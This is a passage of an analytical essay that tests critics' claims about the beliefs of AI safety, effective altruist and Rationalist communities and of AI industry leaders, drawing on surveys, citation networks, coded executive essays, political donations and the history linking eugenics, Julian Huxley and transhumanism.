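The separation between safety and ethics research is real, but the headline figure of 83.1% probably exaggerates it. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51%) had a mixed record. The figures for each field, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, combine to give 83.1% only if every collaboration joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side, and both choices could make the fields look further apart. They also call the connection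 between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors.

The network has a more basic limit as evidence about belief, because a keyword shows only what a paper is about. A researcher who thinks longtermism is absurd can still write about how to stop chatbots from giving dangerous advice. Heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together, and this doesn't show that they hold different views about humanity's future. Roytburg and Miller describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation. Their network also leaves out preprints and forum posts. Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human values, publish mainly on the forum LessWrong, so the network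 may miss the people who best fit the critics' description.

### What members say they believe

Surveys come closer to testing this. The largest recent one is the 2024 survey of effective altruists by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the movement. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report about 1,850 responses, with around 70% of respondents rating AI risks as a top or near-top priority. Respondents were also asked whether they agreed that, for anyone trying to do good, nothing matters more than how their actions affect the very distant future. The average answer was neutral, but respondents were split between agreeing and disagreeing.

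These figures make it likely that many effective altruists worry about AI without being longtermists in this strict sense. If half of the respondents agreed with the statement, for example, at least a fifth of the sample must have ranked AI at or near the top without agreeing. Some of them may still be longtermists in a looser sense, who think the far future is very important but not that it matters most.

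Respondents agreed less with the idea that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. The most common answers were "strongly disagree" and "neither agree nor disagree". Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives is based on this idea, which appears to be a minority view even among effective altruists.

Some of the survey's results also support the critics. People who agreed with the statements about the far future and digital minds tended to give AI a higher priority, and Pedersen and Moss describe the association as moderate. Highly engaged members would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among less engaged members. So the beliefs do go together to some extent, and more so among highly engaged members. But they are only loosely connected even in that group, which would also give 29.6%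 to people alive in the near term and 26.1% to animals, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

A smaller survey seemed to show even less enthusiasm for longtermism. In 2024, the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists and, separately, 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% disagreed. But AE Studio limited the effective altruist survey to people who did not do technical alignment work, so it left out many of those most worried about AI.

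The respondents also misjudged one another, predicting that more than 40% of their fellow members would favour a longtermist focus. AE Studio suggests that the big donors' preferences may have influenced how members saw the movement. If people inside a movement can mistake its funders' opinions for those of its members, a critic who reads mainly what its leaders publish can easily do the same.

AE Studio called effective altruists "lukewarm" about longtermism. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a Rethink Priorities researcher argued that the movement is divided, with its most active members on the longtermist side, and cited answers from more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations. AE Studio replied that its own respondents were also active, since each spent more than five hours a week on a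 cause. The larger samples and the two-peaked distribution of answers support the researcher's view. But a divided movement is almost as much of a problem as a lukewarm one for critics who attribute longtermism to effective altruists, because they can't tell whether someone is a longtermist just from knowing that the person is an effective altruist.

### Transhumanists, cosmists and politics

There is less evidence about transhumanism. The best proxy in recent data may be cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them, which Extropians promoted in the 1990s. In LessWrong's 2024 census, which 279 readers completed, 5% had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. Another 25% wanted to sign up but had not got round to it or could not do so where they lived, 36% were considering it and 30% did not want it. This is far more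 interest than the general public shows, so a critic is right to see a strong transhumanist streak among Rationalists, though not a universal one, since nearly a third of readers rejected cryonics.

The census also helps test the coherence claim. When asked whether they belonged to the effective altruism community, 26% of LessWrong readers said yes, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no. Rationalism and effective altruism are probably the two most closely connected movements in the acronym, yet more readers said no than yes.

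Cosmism is at the other extreme. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, once objected to the acronym by saying that he had never met a cosmist. If one in 20 people in these communities called themselves cosmists, and Habryka had talked about such things with 200 of them chosen at random, the chance of his never meeting one would be about one in 28,000. If the share were one in 100, the chance would be about 13%. Habryka's acquaintances are a small sample, but it is unlikely that many of them call themselves cosmists, unless they keep quiet about it.

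But people can hold cosmist ideas without using the name, and someone who hopes that humans will merge with machines and spread through space agrees with much of what Goertzel wrote in 2010. Habryka's remark is also weak evidence about the founders. Goertzel was research director at Yudkowsky's institute in the late 2000s, before Habryka's generation arrived. Cosmism is therefore more relevant to the history of the early movement than to a description of its present members.

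In the table, "left-wing" combines the census answers of liberals, social democrats, greens, socialists and communists, and "right-wing" combines those of conservatives and reactionaries.

| Group (2024) | Respondents | Left or progressive | Libertarian | Right or conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, Rethink Priorities | 2,078 | 70% | 7% | 5% |
| Effective altruists, AE Studio | About 250 | About 80% | Not given | 2 people |
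| Alignment researchers, AE Studio | About 125 | About 55% | Not given | 4 people |
| LessWrong readers | 279 | 63% | 28% | 6% |

A critic who attributes right-wing politics to the typical member is therefore wrong. The high share of libertarians on LessWrong fits its Extropian origins, but effective altruists look quite different politically, which is another sign that the strands don't all share the same beliefs.

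People chose whether to answer all of these surveys, and nobody has a full list of members to compare the respondents with. AE Studio recruited almost entirely through forum posts and promised to donate $40 for each eligible response. One person later admitted to answering its survey of alignment researchers partly for the donation, while doubting that they counted as one. CaML's more recent *What is the alignment community thinking* shows how unrepresentative a sample can be. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, surveyed 14 researchers, and a commenter pointed out that about five of them worked mainly on animals or digital minds. Such biases could shift the percentages considerably, but they are less likely to explain why several surveys with different organisers all found disagreement over beliefs that the bundle treats as shared.

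### Concern outside the bundle

Some people feared intelligent machines before most of the bundle existed. In 1951 Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay that as machines became more capable, "the catastrophe" of their dominance would come nearer. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the passage as a sign that existential risk has long been part of thinking about AI. Extropianism emerged 28 years after Wiener's essay, and neither man relied on a calculation about future lives.

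The concern is now common among AI researchers. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and AI Impacts grew out of the Rationalist community, so a sceptic may suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. Even if the true share is half as large, it is hard to believe that they are all longtermists or transhumanists, though some may have picked up the argument from people who are.

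Members of the public are even less likely to hold this bundle of beliefs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults in May 2023, 61% agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future. Donald Trump's voters were more likely to agree (70%) than Joe Biden's (60%), and evangelical Christians, few of whom want a posthuman future, were more likely than other respondents to agree strongly.

But people can agree with a pollster's statement without making the issue a priority. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. Many respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll probably have a vaguer and weaker worry than the one Gebru and Torres set out to explain. A better test would compare, within one sample, the fears of people who know about the movement with those of people who don't. Rethink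 Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, could support this comparison because it covered both awareness of effective altruism and concern about AI.

These cases show that people can fear advanced AI without accepting the bundle, but the bundle may still have helped create the movement. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's transhumanism may explain why they took up the problem decades before most computer scientists did, even if someone who starts worrying today has quite different reasons.

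The founders may also have shaped which dangers the field studies. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers defining AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, but finds that people in the field tend to define its goal in terms of catastrophes that future systems might cause. This emphasis would make sense if people preoccupied with extinction had set the agenda, but also if catastrophe were the most serious danger. The paper also describes a trend towards treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, like the work of making aircraft and power stations reliable. Engineers who enter the field this way work on some of the founders' questions but may never have encountered their philosophy.

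## Do AI industry leaders hold the beliefs attributed to them?

Critics of AI industry optimism tend to quote the same few people. One is Marc Andreessen, whose beliefs are easy to establish because he has published them at length. But critics often describe the leaders of the whole AI industry, or all of Silicon Valley, in the same terms, even though most of those people have never written a manifesto.

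Critics attribute two kinds of belief to AI industry leaders: faith in technology, and a preference for free markets and small government. The Californian Ideology contains both, but a person can easily hold one without the other. The best evidence on faith in technology comes from a 2025 study of essays by executives and investors, and the best evidence on politics comes from a 2017 survey of company founders.

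### Scoring what executives write

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for excessive and uncritical trust in technology to solve social problems. The "doctrine" combines four habits that earlier critics had described: seeing social problems as technical, looking for a single fix, assuming technology works better than other approaches, and having an almost religious confidence in its power. In theory, each habit strengthens the next. An official who sees poor schooling as a technical problem buys laptops, takes any improvement as proof technology works best, and approaches the next problem the same way.

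Pérez-Urbina identified 19 people with great power over how companies fund, develop and deploy AI. They were the chief executives and technology chiefs of the leading generative AI companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia, the managing partners of large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. In March 2025, Pérez-Urbina searched for texts of at least 750 words that members of this group had published since 2017, and found 32 book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts. Pérez-Urbina then selected 14 texts, two from each of the seven people who had written most on the subject: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

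Pérez-Urbina went through these texts sentence by sentence, using 12 codes for aspects of the doctrine, matching codes for sentences that contradict it, and ten codes for ways of responding to concerns about AI. The sentence "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", for example, gets one code for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for promising a utopian future. Each code has a weight of 1 or 2. Adding up the weighted counts per 1,000 words gives every text a pro score and an anti score, from which Pérez-Urbina calculated two measures:

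Adherence = pro score − anti score

Balance = the smaller score / (pro score + anti score)

In the paper's worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, which contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Responses to concerns add 2 more, for a pro score of 10. If the anti score is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, where a positive value means that the text leans towards the doctrine. Balance is then 5 / 15 = 0.33, on a scale from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

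The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the scores varied widely. Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided in their support. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against the doctrine, while a 2020 article in which Pichai called for AI regulation and a 2017 essay by Khosla leaned slightly against it. Pérez-Urbina concludes that these leaders are not a monolithic group, which counts against attributing a single "Silicon Valley ideology" to them.

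Other results favour the critics:

- Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress.
- Sentences that directly contradicted the doctrine's core ideas were extremely rare.
- Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledged a risk and then made a move that favoured the doctrine, such as proposing a technical remedy. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no risks at all.
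- Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, and four of those five also became less balanced.
- Eighteen of the 19 leaders did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Musk was the one who did.

### How much the scoring decides

Pérez-Urbina chose the codes and weights and reports no second coder. In this kind of research, two people often code the same texts independently and report how often they agree, so that readers can tell whether the codes describe the texts or one reader's reaction to them. This check would have been especially useful here because several codes require a judgement about excess. To find an "overemphasis" on efficiency, for example, a coder must first decide how much emphasis would be right. Pérez-Urbina openly takes a position, describing the paper as written against the doctrine by a "concerned techno-optimist".

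The codes for responses to concerns are the most problematic, because eight of the ten count in favour of the doctrine. It is reasonable to count dismissing a concern this way, but the scheme also counts refuting a concern with a counter-argument, acknowledging a concern that somebody else has raised, and proposing a technical remedy, which gets double weight. The two codes that count against the doctrine are acknowledging a risk directly and proposing a remedy that is not mainly technical. Suppose an executive writes that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen, and then proposes a filter that blocks dangerous questions. The warning scores one point against the doctrine and the filter two points for it. An engineer who warned that ice can form on aircraft wings and proposed heating them would get the same score.

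The finding about 13 of the 14 texts is partly a result of the method, because an author who acknowledged a risk could avoid the pattern only by writing a whole essay or chapter without answering an objection or mentioning a technical safeguard. Even Amodei's 2023 remarks, which scored strongly against the doctrine, are among the 13, so the pattern does not separate believers from doubters. A count of how often executives proposed technical remedies instead of laws would be more informative, since someone can sensibly want both.

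The weights can also change a text's overall score. If the 2 points for responses in the worked example came from two sentences that proposed technical remedies, counting such remedies as neutral would lower the text's adherence from 5 to 3. Counting them as taking the risk seriously, with the same weight as any other remedy, would lower it to 1, and the text would look almost evenly divided. Reclassifying remedies would probably have less effect on the wide variation between authors. Andreessen's manifesto acknowledges no risks to remedy, so its score would hardly change.

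The rise in scores over time is weak evidence because it depends on two texts per author. If every author's score had been as likely to fall as to rise, five or more of the seven would still have risen about 23% of the time. Pérez-Urbina also preferred to pick two different types of text for each author, so it is hard to tell whether an author's views changed or only the occasion did. Amodei's earlier text was a statement for a government summit on AI safety, and his later one was an essay about AI's benefits. Altman's score jumped between July and September 2024. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience or the moment. Commercial pressure could also have changed what executives said without changing what they thought.

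The pause letter is even weaker evidence. Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Demis Hassabis did not sign it, but two months later all four signed the statement on extinction risk. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter either, because he thought it asked for too little.

This systematic sample still favours leaders who publish more. Investors make up five of the 19 leaders (26%) but wrote six of the 14 texts (43%). Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that qualified. Pérez-Urbina says that the scores are a guide for closer reading and do not objectively measure anyone's beliefs. That caution is right, because a communications department may have helped write a chief executive's article.

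Pérez-Urbina concedes that the doctrine may be less coherent in practice than the paper's definition suggests, with parts that are more fragmented or opportunistic. Ten of the 14 texts contain both utopian promises and claims about progress, but this overlap does not settle whether the doctrine is coherent. These are the two most common themes in the corpus, and if each appeared in 12 texts, we would expect about ten to contain both by chance. The two beliefs are logically linked, however, because someone who thinks that technology drives progress, and sees it improving quickly, has a reason to expect a much better future. Altman argues this way in "The Intelligence Age", where thousands of years of accumulated discoveries lead to AI and AI leads to shared prosperity. The coherence claim is well supported for these two beliefs, but a critic would need separate evidence to include free markets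 in the doctrine.

### Two readings of the same essays

Pérez-Urbina gave "The Intelligence Age" one of the highest scores for adherence, but classed Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" as "Benign Techno-Optimism", which combines great hopes for technology with serious attention to risks and non-technical remedies. By contrast, Barkett (2026) finds in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that the two essays have an identical ideological structure.

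According to Barkett, Altman and Amodei both make prophecies while denying that they are prophets. They present AGI as the next stage of history, mention risks without letting them affect the forecast, and make their own companies seem indispensable without advertising them. Some of this critique is persuasive. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, but then predicts the end of most disease and a doubling of the human lifespan. Altman describes a path from the Stone Age through agriculture and industry to an "Intelligence Age" as if nobody had to choose it.

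It is hard to see what Amodei or Altman could have written that would count against Barkett's reading. Amodei discusses five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the slow pace of the physical world and the lack of data. Barkett grants that this is a real attempt at analysis, but says it serves rhetorically to make optimistic predictions look carefully derived. Altman says very little about risk, and Barkett treats his brevity as the manner of a prophet. If both long and short caveats would fit Barkett's theory, the caveats are not evidence for it. Golumbia's account of cyberlibertarianism had the same weakness.

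Barkett does offer one useful test, which is whether an author's doubts narrow the claims that follow. Amodei's essay at least partly passes it. He doubts that AI could produce a century of biological progress in a single year, citing the time experiments take. His prediction is still enormously optimistic, but his doubts have made it more modest.

Barkett also infers that the two texts resemble each other partly because both authors run AI companies, since competitors have good reasons to sound different. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only texts by people in that position. A better test would add equally hopeful essays by people with no stake in an AI company. If those essays had the same structure, optimism about AI would explain the resemblance at least as well as running a company does.

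### Applying one method to both sides

Nobody appears to have scored texts by people who fear AI as Pérez-Urbina scored texts by executives. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the executives' trust in technical remedies is unusually high. A safety researcher who feared extinction and proposed better methods for controlling AI would also score double points for techno-supremacy, while Yudkowsky's call for governments to stop AI research would count against techno-supremacy.

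In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) qualitatively compared both sides using three texts: Andreessen's manifesto, a statement of the AI problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role technology plays, and whether people can change its course. They argue that all three outlooks treat AI's path as predetermined. Their own findings fit this poorly, since MIRI calls for an international halt or strict controls and DAIR says that people can reshape or reject AI. Because they used only one text for each outlook, the comparison also can't show how common any of these positions is.

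A fairer scoring scheme would record what an author proposes before deciding which side the proposal favours. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses codes of this kind for research papers. Each code names a risk or a remedy, and a separate label records whether the paper endorses, contests or only describes it. Executives' essays and AI risk texts could be coded the same way.

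In the closest thing to a two-sided study, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two people checked a sample. The guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. Where an optimist and a pessimist contradicted each other, about two-thirds of their basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. On the same topic, the two sides relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

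In one comparison, Koçak and colleagues examine Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The two disagree about whether the gains will spread widely, whether displaced workers will find new work without government help, and what society owes to people who lose out. Altman's stated optimism therefore depends partly on predictions that evidence could overturn. It could still be ideological in one of Geuss's senses, since someone who expects his own company's gains to reach everyone can easily mistake a group's interest for the general interest. Koçak and colleagues analyse only the reasons people give in public, and say that these may differ from their private ones.

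### What technology founders told a survey

A survey can reach the many founders who don't publish essays or appear on podcasts. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra sent questions to 4,245 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of these, 691 replied (16%), and the paper analyses the 603 who were in the United States or had US citizenship. The typical respondent was a millionaire who ran a company with about 100 employees. In the same week of February 2017 they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public, about 70 of whom were millionaires.

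The founders were mostly Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. Most favoured higher taxes on people earning over $250,000 a year (76%) and universal health care even if it meant raising taxes (82%). But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

The surveys also asked people to choose between four policy combinations. "Redistribute" here means taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes, and "regulate" means regulating business tightly.

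| Group (2017) | Redistribute and regulate | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

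Fewer than one in five founders chose "neither", the answer to expect from libertarians, who object both to taxing some people to support others and to regulating business. When Broockman and colleagues asked whether people would like a government that did nothing except provide defence and policing, 23.5% of founders agreed, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors. Among ordinary Democrats, 43.8% also agreed, even though about 90% wanted to tax the wealthy for social programmes. Many members of the public must have agreed without thinking through what such a government would not do, so the choice between four policies is the better evidence.

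The survey supports half of what Barbrook and Cameron said. Most founders wanted business free of tight regulation, but they also wanted the state to tax them and spend the money on other people. Their hostility to regulation also had limits. Founders and ordinary Democrats gave almost the same average answer when asked whether regulation of business does more harm than good, with no industry named. They differed much more on the power of employers over workers.

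To test whether technology founders were simply defending their own industry, the researchers asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists' was unfair. Technology founders gain nothing from higher flower prices, so their answers suggest a general belief in market prices.

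A later survey found a similar pattern among Stanford undergraduates, who had not yet made any money. Among computer science students, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. The students may have been thinking of their future careers, but that would not easily explain why so many wanted high taxes on the rich.

Gregory Ferenstein, who worked on the survey, argued in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics* that a radical optimism about the future unites the founders' opinions. He reported that 80% would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but held growth back. On this view, founders oppose rules that slow companies down and support taxes that spread the gains. He also considered whether founders are opportunists who support liberal causes except where these would cost them money. Their answers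 to the florist question and their support for taxes on themselves count against a crude version of that explanation. But the idea that optimism unites their opinions came largely from interviews, and most people who prefer growth to equality do not expect a technological utopia.

The survey is also limited as evidence about AI leaders because it covered technology companies in general, took place more than five years before ChatGPT, and drew its names from people listed in 2013. Someone who ran a company with 100 employees in 2017 may have little in common with Altman or Musk.

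### What has changed since 2017

No later survey seems to have asked founders the same questions, so the evidence about change comes mainly from endorsements, donations and votes. Neil Malhotra, who also helped organise the earlier survey, suggested in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) that technology leaders had moved right on issues such as Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but he called this a conjecture without survey evidence.

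Some prominent leaders changed sides. Semafor reported in July 2024 that Trump supporters had been almost impossible to find in the industry in 2016, but that Andreessen, Musk and the investor David Sacks were now among his donors. A Washington Post analysis, quoted by FlowingData (2025), attributes the change partly to anger at how the Biden administration treated the industry and partly to Republican promises to embrace cryptocurrency and limit AI regulation.

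Some of these people could have changed parties while keeping the same views. A founder who wanted high taxes and light regulation could support Barack Obama, whose administration, by Malhotra's account, regulated technology companies fairly lightly. Joe Biden's administration brought an antitrust case against Google and regulated the industry more actively, so the same founder had to decide which preference mattered more. American Affairs cites the 2017 survey to argue that tension between technology leaders and Democrats is old. That tension would explain why someone who had always disliked regulation left the party, but not why someone formed new opinions about race or free speech.

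Figures for billionaires' donations are a poor guide to the industry as a whole. Newser's *A Look at How Billionaires Are Quietly Swaying Elections* repeats the Washington Post's finding that more than 80% of federal donations by the 100 wealthiest Americans in 2024 went to Republicans. Lake (2026), in *Money usually wins elections*, reports that by July billionaires had given more than $433 million towards the 2026 midterm elections, nearly 80% of it in support of Republicans. Both figures include people who made their fortunes outside technology, and both count dollars rather than donors. Musk alone gave $90 million, about a fifth of the 2026 total.

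Riccardi (2025) reports in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* that almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters voted against Trump in 2024. Those voters include teachers and nurses as well as engineers, so the result is weak evidence about the industry's employees, but it is a reason not to assume they share their employers' politics.

The investors were divided. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, but Fortune (2024) reported that John O'Farrell, a general partner at their firm, supported Kamala Harris. Quartz described a survey of signatories of the "VCs for Kamala" pledge, in which 98% agreed that a "handful of billionaires" could not accurately represent the technology industry's views. Harris's supporters could be expected to agree, and the survey didn't measure how many other investors shared their view. But Khosla also signed the pledge, so he and Andreessen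 supported opposing candidates even though Khosla's 2024 essay on AI and Andreessen's manifesto were among the texts that Pérez-Urbina scored highest for techno-supremacy.

Amodei and Altman both expect AI to bring enormous benefits, but by 2026 their companies were funding opposite sides of a campaign over how far governments should control it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that a very small group of companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Andreessen and Horowitz, gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That total combines donors with opposing aims. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, were using money from OpenAI and Andreessen's firm to block state rules on AI. *Anthropic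 CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reports that Amodei gave the money to a group that favours safeguards. A June 2026 headline on Fortune's *Political donations* page described a $27 million "proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI over a congressional seat in Manhattan.

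## What descent from eugenics or far-right thought proves

Both groups of critics trace the views they oppose to earlier movements and thinkers. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people building it "as a result". Critics of industry optimism trace Andreessen's manifesto and e/acc to the Italian Futurists, whose leader helped launch Fascism, and to Nick Land, an English philosopher who came to oppose democracy.

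Tracing a group's ideas to a discredited source can be accurate and still prove little against the group. Chemists, for example, inherited alchemists' equipment. How much the link proves depends on whether the later group actually got the idea from the earlier one, whether it kept the part that discredited the earlier one, and whether the same link would also discredit many other people.

### From Galton to Huxley

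Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He wanted more children born to people he considered able and fewer born to others. American states later sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and the Nazis sterilised about 400,000 before they turned to murder.

Galton became honorary president of Britain's main eugenics society soon after its founding in 1907. Julian Huxley, the biologist who gave transhumanism its name, is a direct and well-documented link between that society and transhumanism. According to *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025), he became a fellow of the society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and served as vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and as president from 1959 to 1962.

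Globaia is slightly wrong to date Huxley's transhumanism to his presidency of the Eugenics Society. Dunér found that Huxley sketched the idea in February 1951, lectured on it that year and published his essay "Transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president. The correction hardly helps transhumanists, because Huxley had already belonged to the society for 26 years by 1951.

Scholars disagree about how much eugenics the idea contained. Some think Huxley mainly wanted to improve people through social and cultural change. Dunér finds that he also had biological change in mind. Huxley proposed, for example, that couples could choose to raise a child conceived with sperm from a selected donor. He promoted eugenic laws in the 1930s, but his later eugenics was not based on race and did not necessarily involve coercion.

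### From Huxley to the Extropians

The next link, from Huxley to modern transhumanism, is the weakest. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, says he coined "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1990 and that Huxley's use of the word came to light years later. Natasha Vita-More, another early leader, calls the supposed connection a "misunderstanding".

Dunér checked this against the Extropians' magazine. In 1991 More published a list of futuristic words there, crediting "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to himself. Both credits were wrong, since Huxley had coined "transhumanism" in English but not "transhuman". The magazine's new list in 1993 left out Huxley's name. More had also recommended a book on longevity that mentioned Huxley's "trans-humans".

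More had therefore come across Huxley's name by 1991, but that doesn't show that he had learned Huxley's doctrine. Dunér accepts that More may have invented transhumanism independently, and thinks the broader trends behind the movement would probably have developed in the same way if Huxley had never coined the word. More and Huxley clearly shared the idea that the human species is unfinished and should take charge of its own evolution.

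The Extropians dropped Huxley's enthusiasm for planning by a scientific elite. They wanted individuals to decide for themselves whether to use enhancement technologies, and More rejected central control altogether. Dunér also points out a parallel between Nick Bostrom and the eugenicist Herbert Brewer. Brewer suggested in 1935 that parents would feel closer to a child conceived from a chosen donor, and Bostrom speculated in 2003 that some parents might find it easier to love a genetically enhanced child. Dunér does not show that Bostrom had read Brewer, so this is only a resemblance.

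If eugenics was objectionable because it used force and made false claims about race and class, then the Extropians gave up the worst of it by basing their transhumanism on individual choice. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics because they think the more basic fault was ranking people by intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism's trial of scoring members partly by IQ suggests that some people in these movements continued to do this.

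### Bostrom's email

The chain is easy to document again once it reaches Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because both posted to the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom's best-known message there dates from 1996, when he was a student in London. According to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, Bostrom wrote that black people are more stupid than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that most people would hear it as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur.

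The email became public in January 2023. Bostrom explains in *Apology for an Old Email* that he had heard someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material and decided to publish the worst of his own messages first. The email came from a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, and he says he apologised for it within 24 hours at the time. In the 2023 apology he repudiated it completely and said it did not represent his views "then or now".

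That is hard to reconcile with an email in which he said he thought the claim was true. Bostrom attributed some differences in cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrients and health care. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his field and that he would leave the question to others. Torres is therefore right that Bostrom did not reject the claim itself, although he left the question open rather than asserting an answer. That August an Oxford University investigation concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

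Effective altruists disagreed about how to respond. *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023) unequivocally condemned Bostrom's words on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka objected that the statement made a false claim and misrepresented the community it spoke for. Readers gave his comment a score of 177, but we can infer little from this about what they thought of the email, because his objection was to the statement.

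The email is good evidence about Bostrom in 1996 and about what people could say on the list, but it isn't evidence about AI. His 2002 paper on existential risk is a better place to look for eugenics in his work on extinction. There he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until the species became less capable. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that critics have called this concern eugenicist, and it is one of the eugenicists' central fears.

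"Existential Risks", Bostrom's 2002 paper, lists among its dangers the possibility that humanity will become less intelligent because less intellectually accomplished people have more children. Bostrom did not give this much weight. The paper notes that IQ scores had been rising, and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would probably make the problem irrelevant. Deleting the passage would also not affect anything he wrote about AI. The basic argument for AI risk concern doesn't require any claim about differences between groups of people.

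Critics of AGI also argue that the idea of "general intelligence" itself comes from the tradition of IQ testing. In 2023, Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 took a definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics, which also asserted average IQ differences between racial groups. This borrowing is documented, but the researchers worked at a company building AI. Fear of AI doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, because a system could be dangerous if it were merely good at hacking, persuasion and planning.

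One eugenic theme does connect directly to AI risk. Yudkowsky has proposed that humanity stop AI development and use the time to make some people smarter, so they can work out how to build AI safely. This proposal keeps Huxley's hope of improving human abilities by biological means. But Yudkowsky offers it as a remedy for a danger he already believes in, so someone could reject the remedy and still accept his account of the danger.

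### Race science in Rationalist circles

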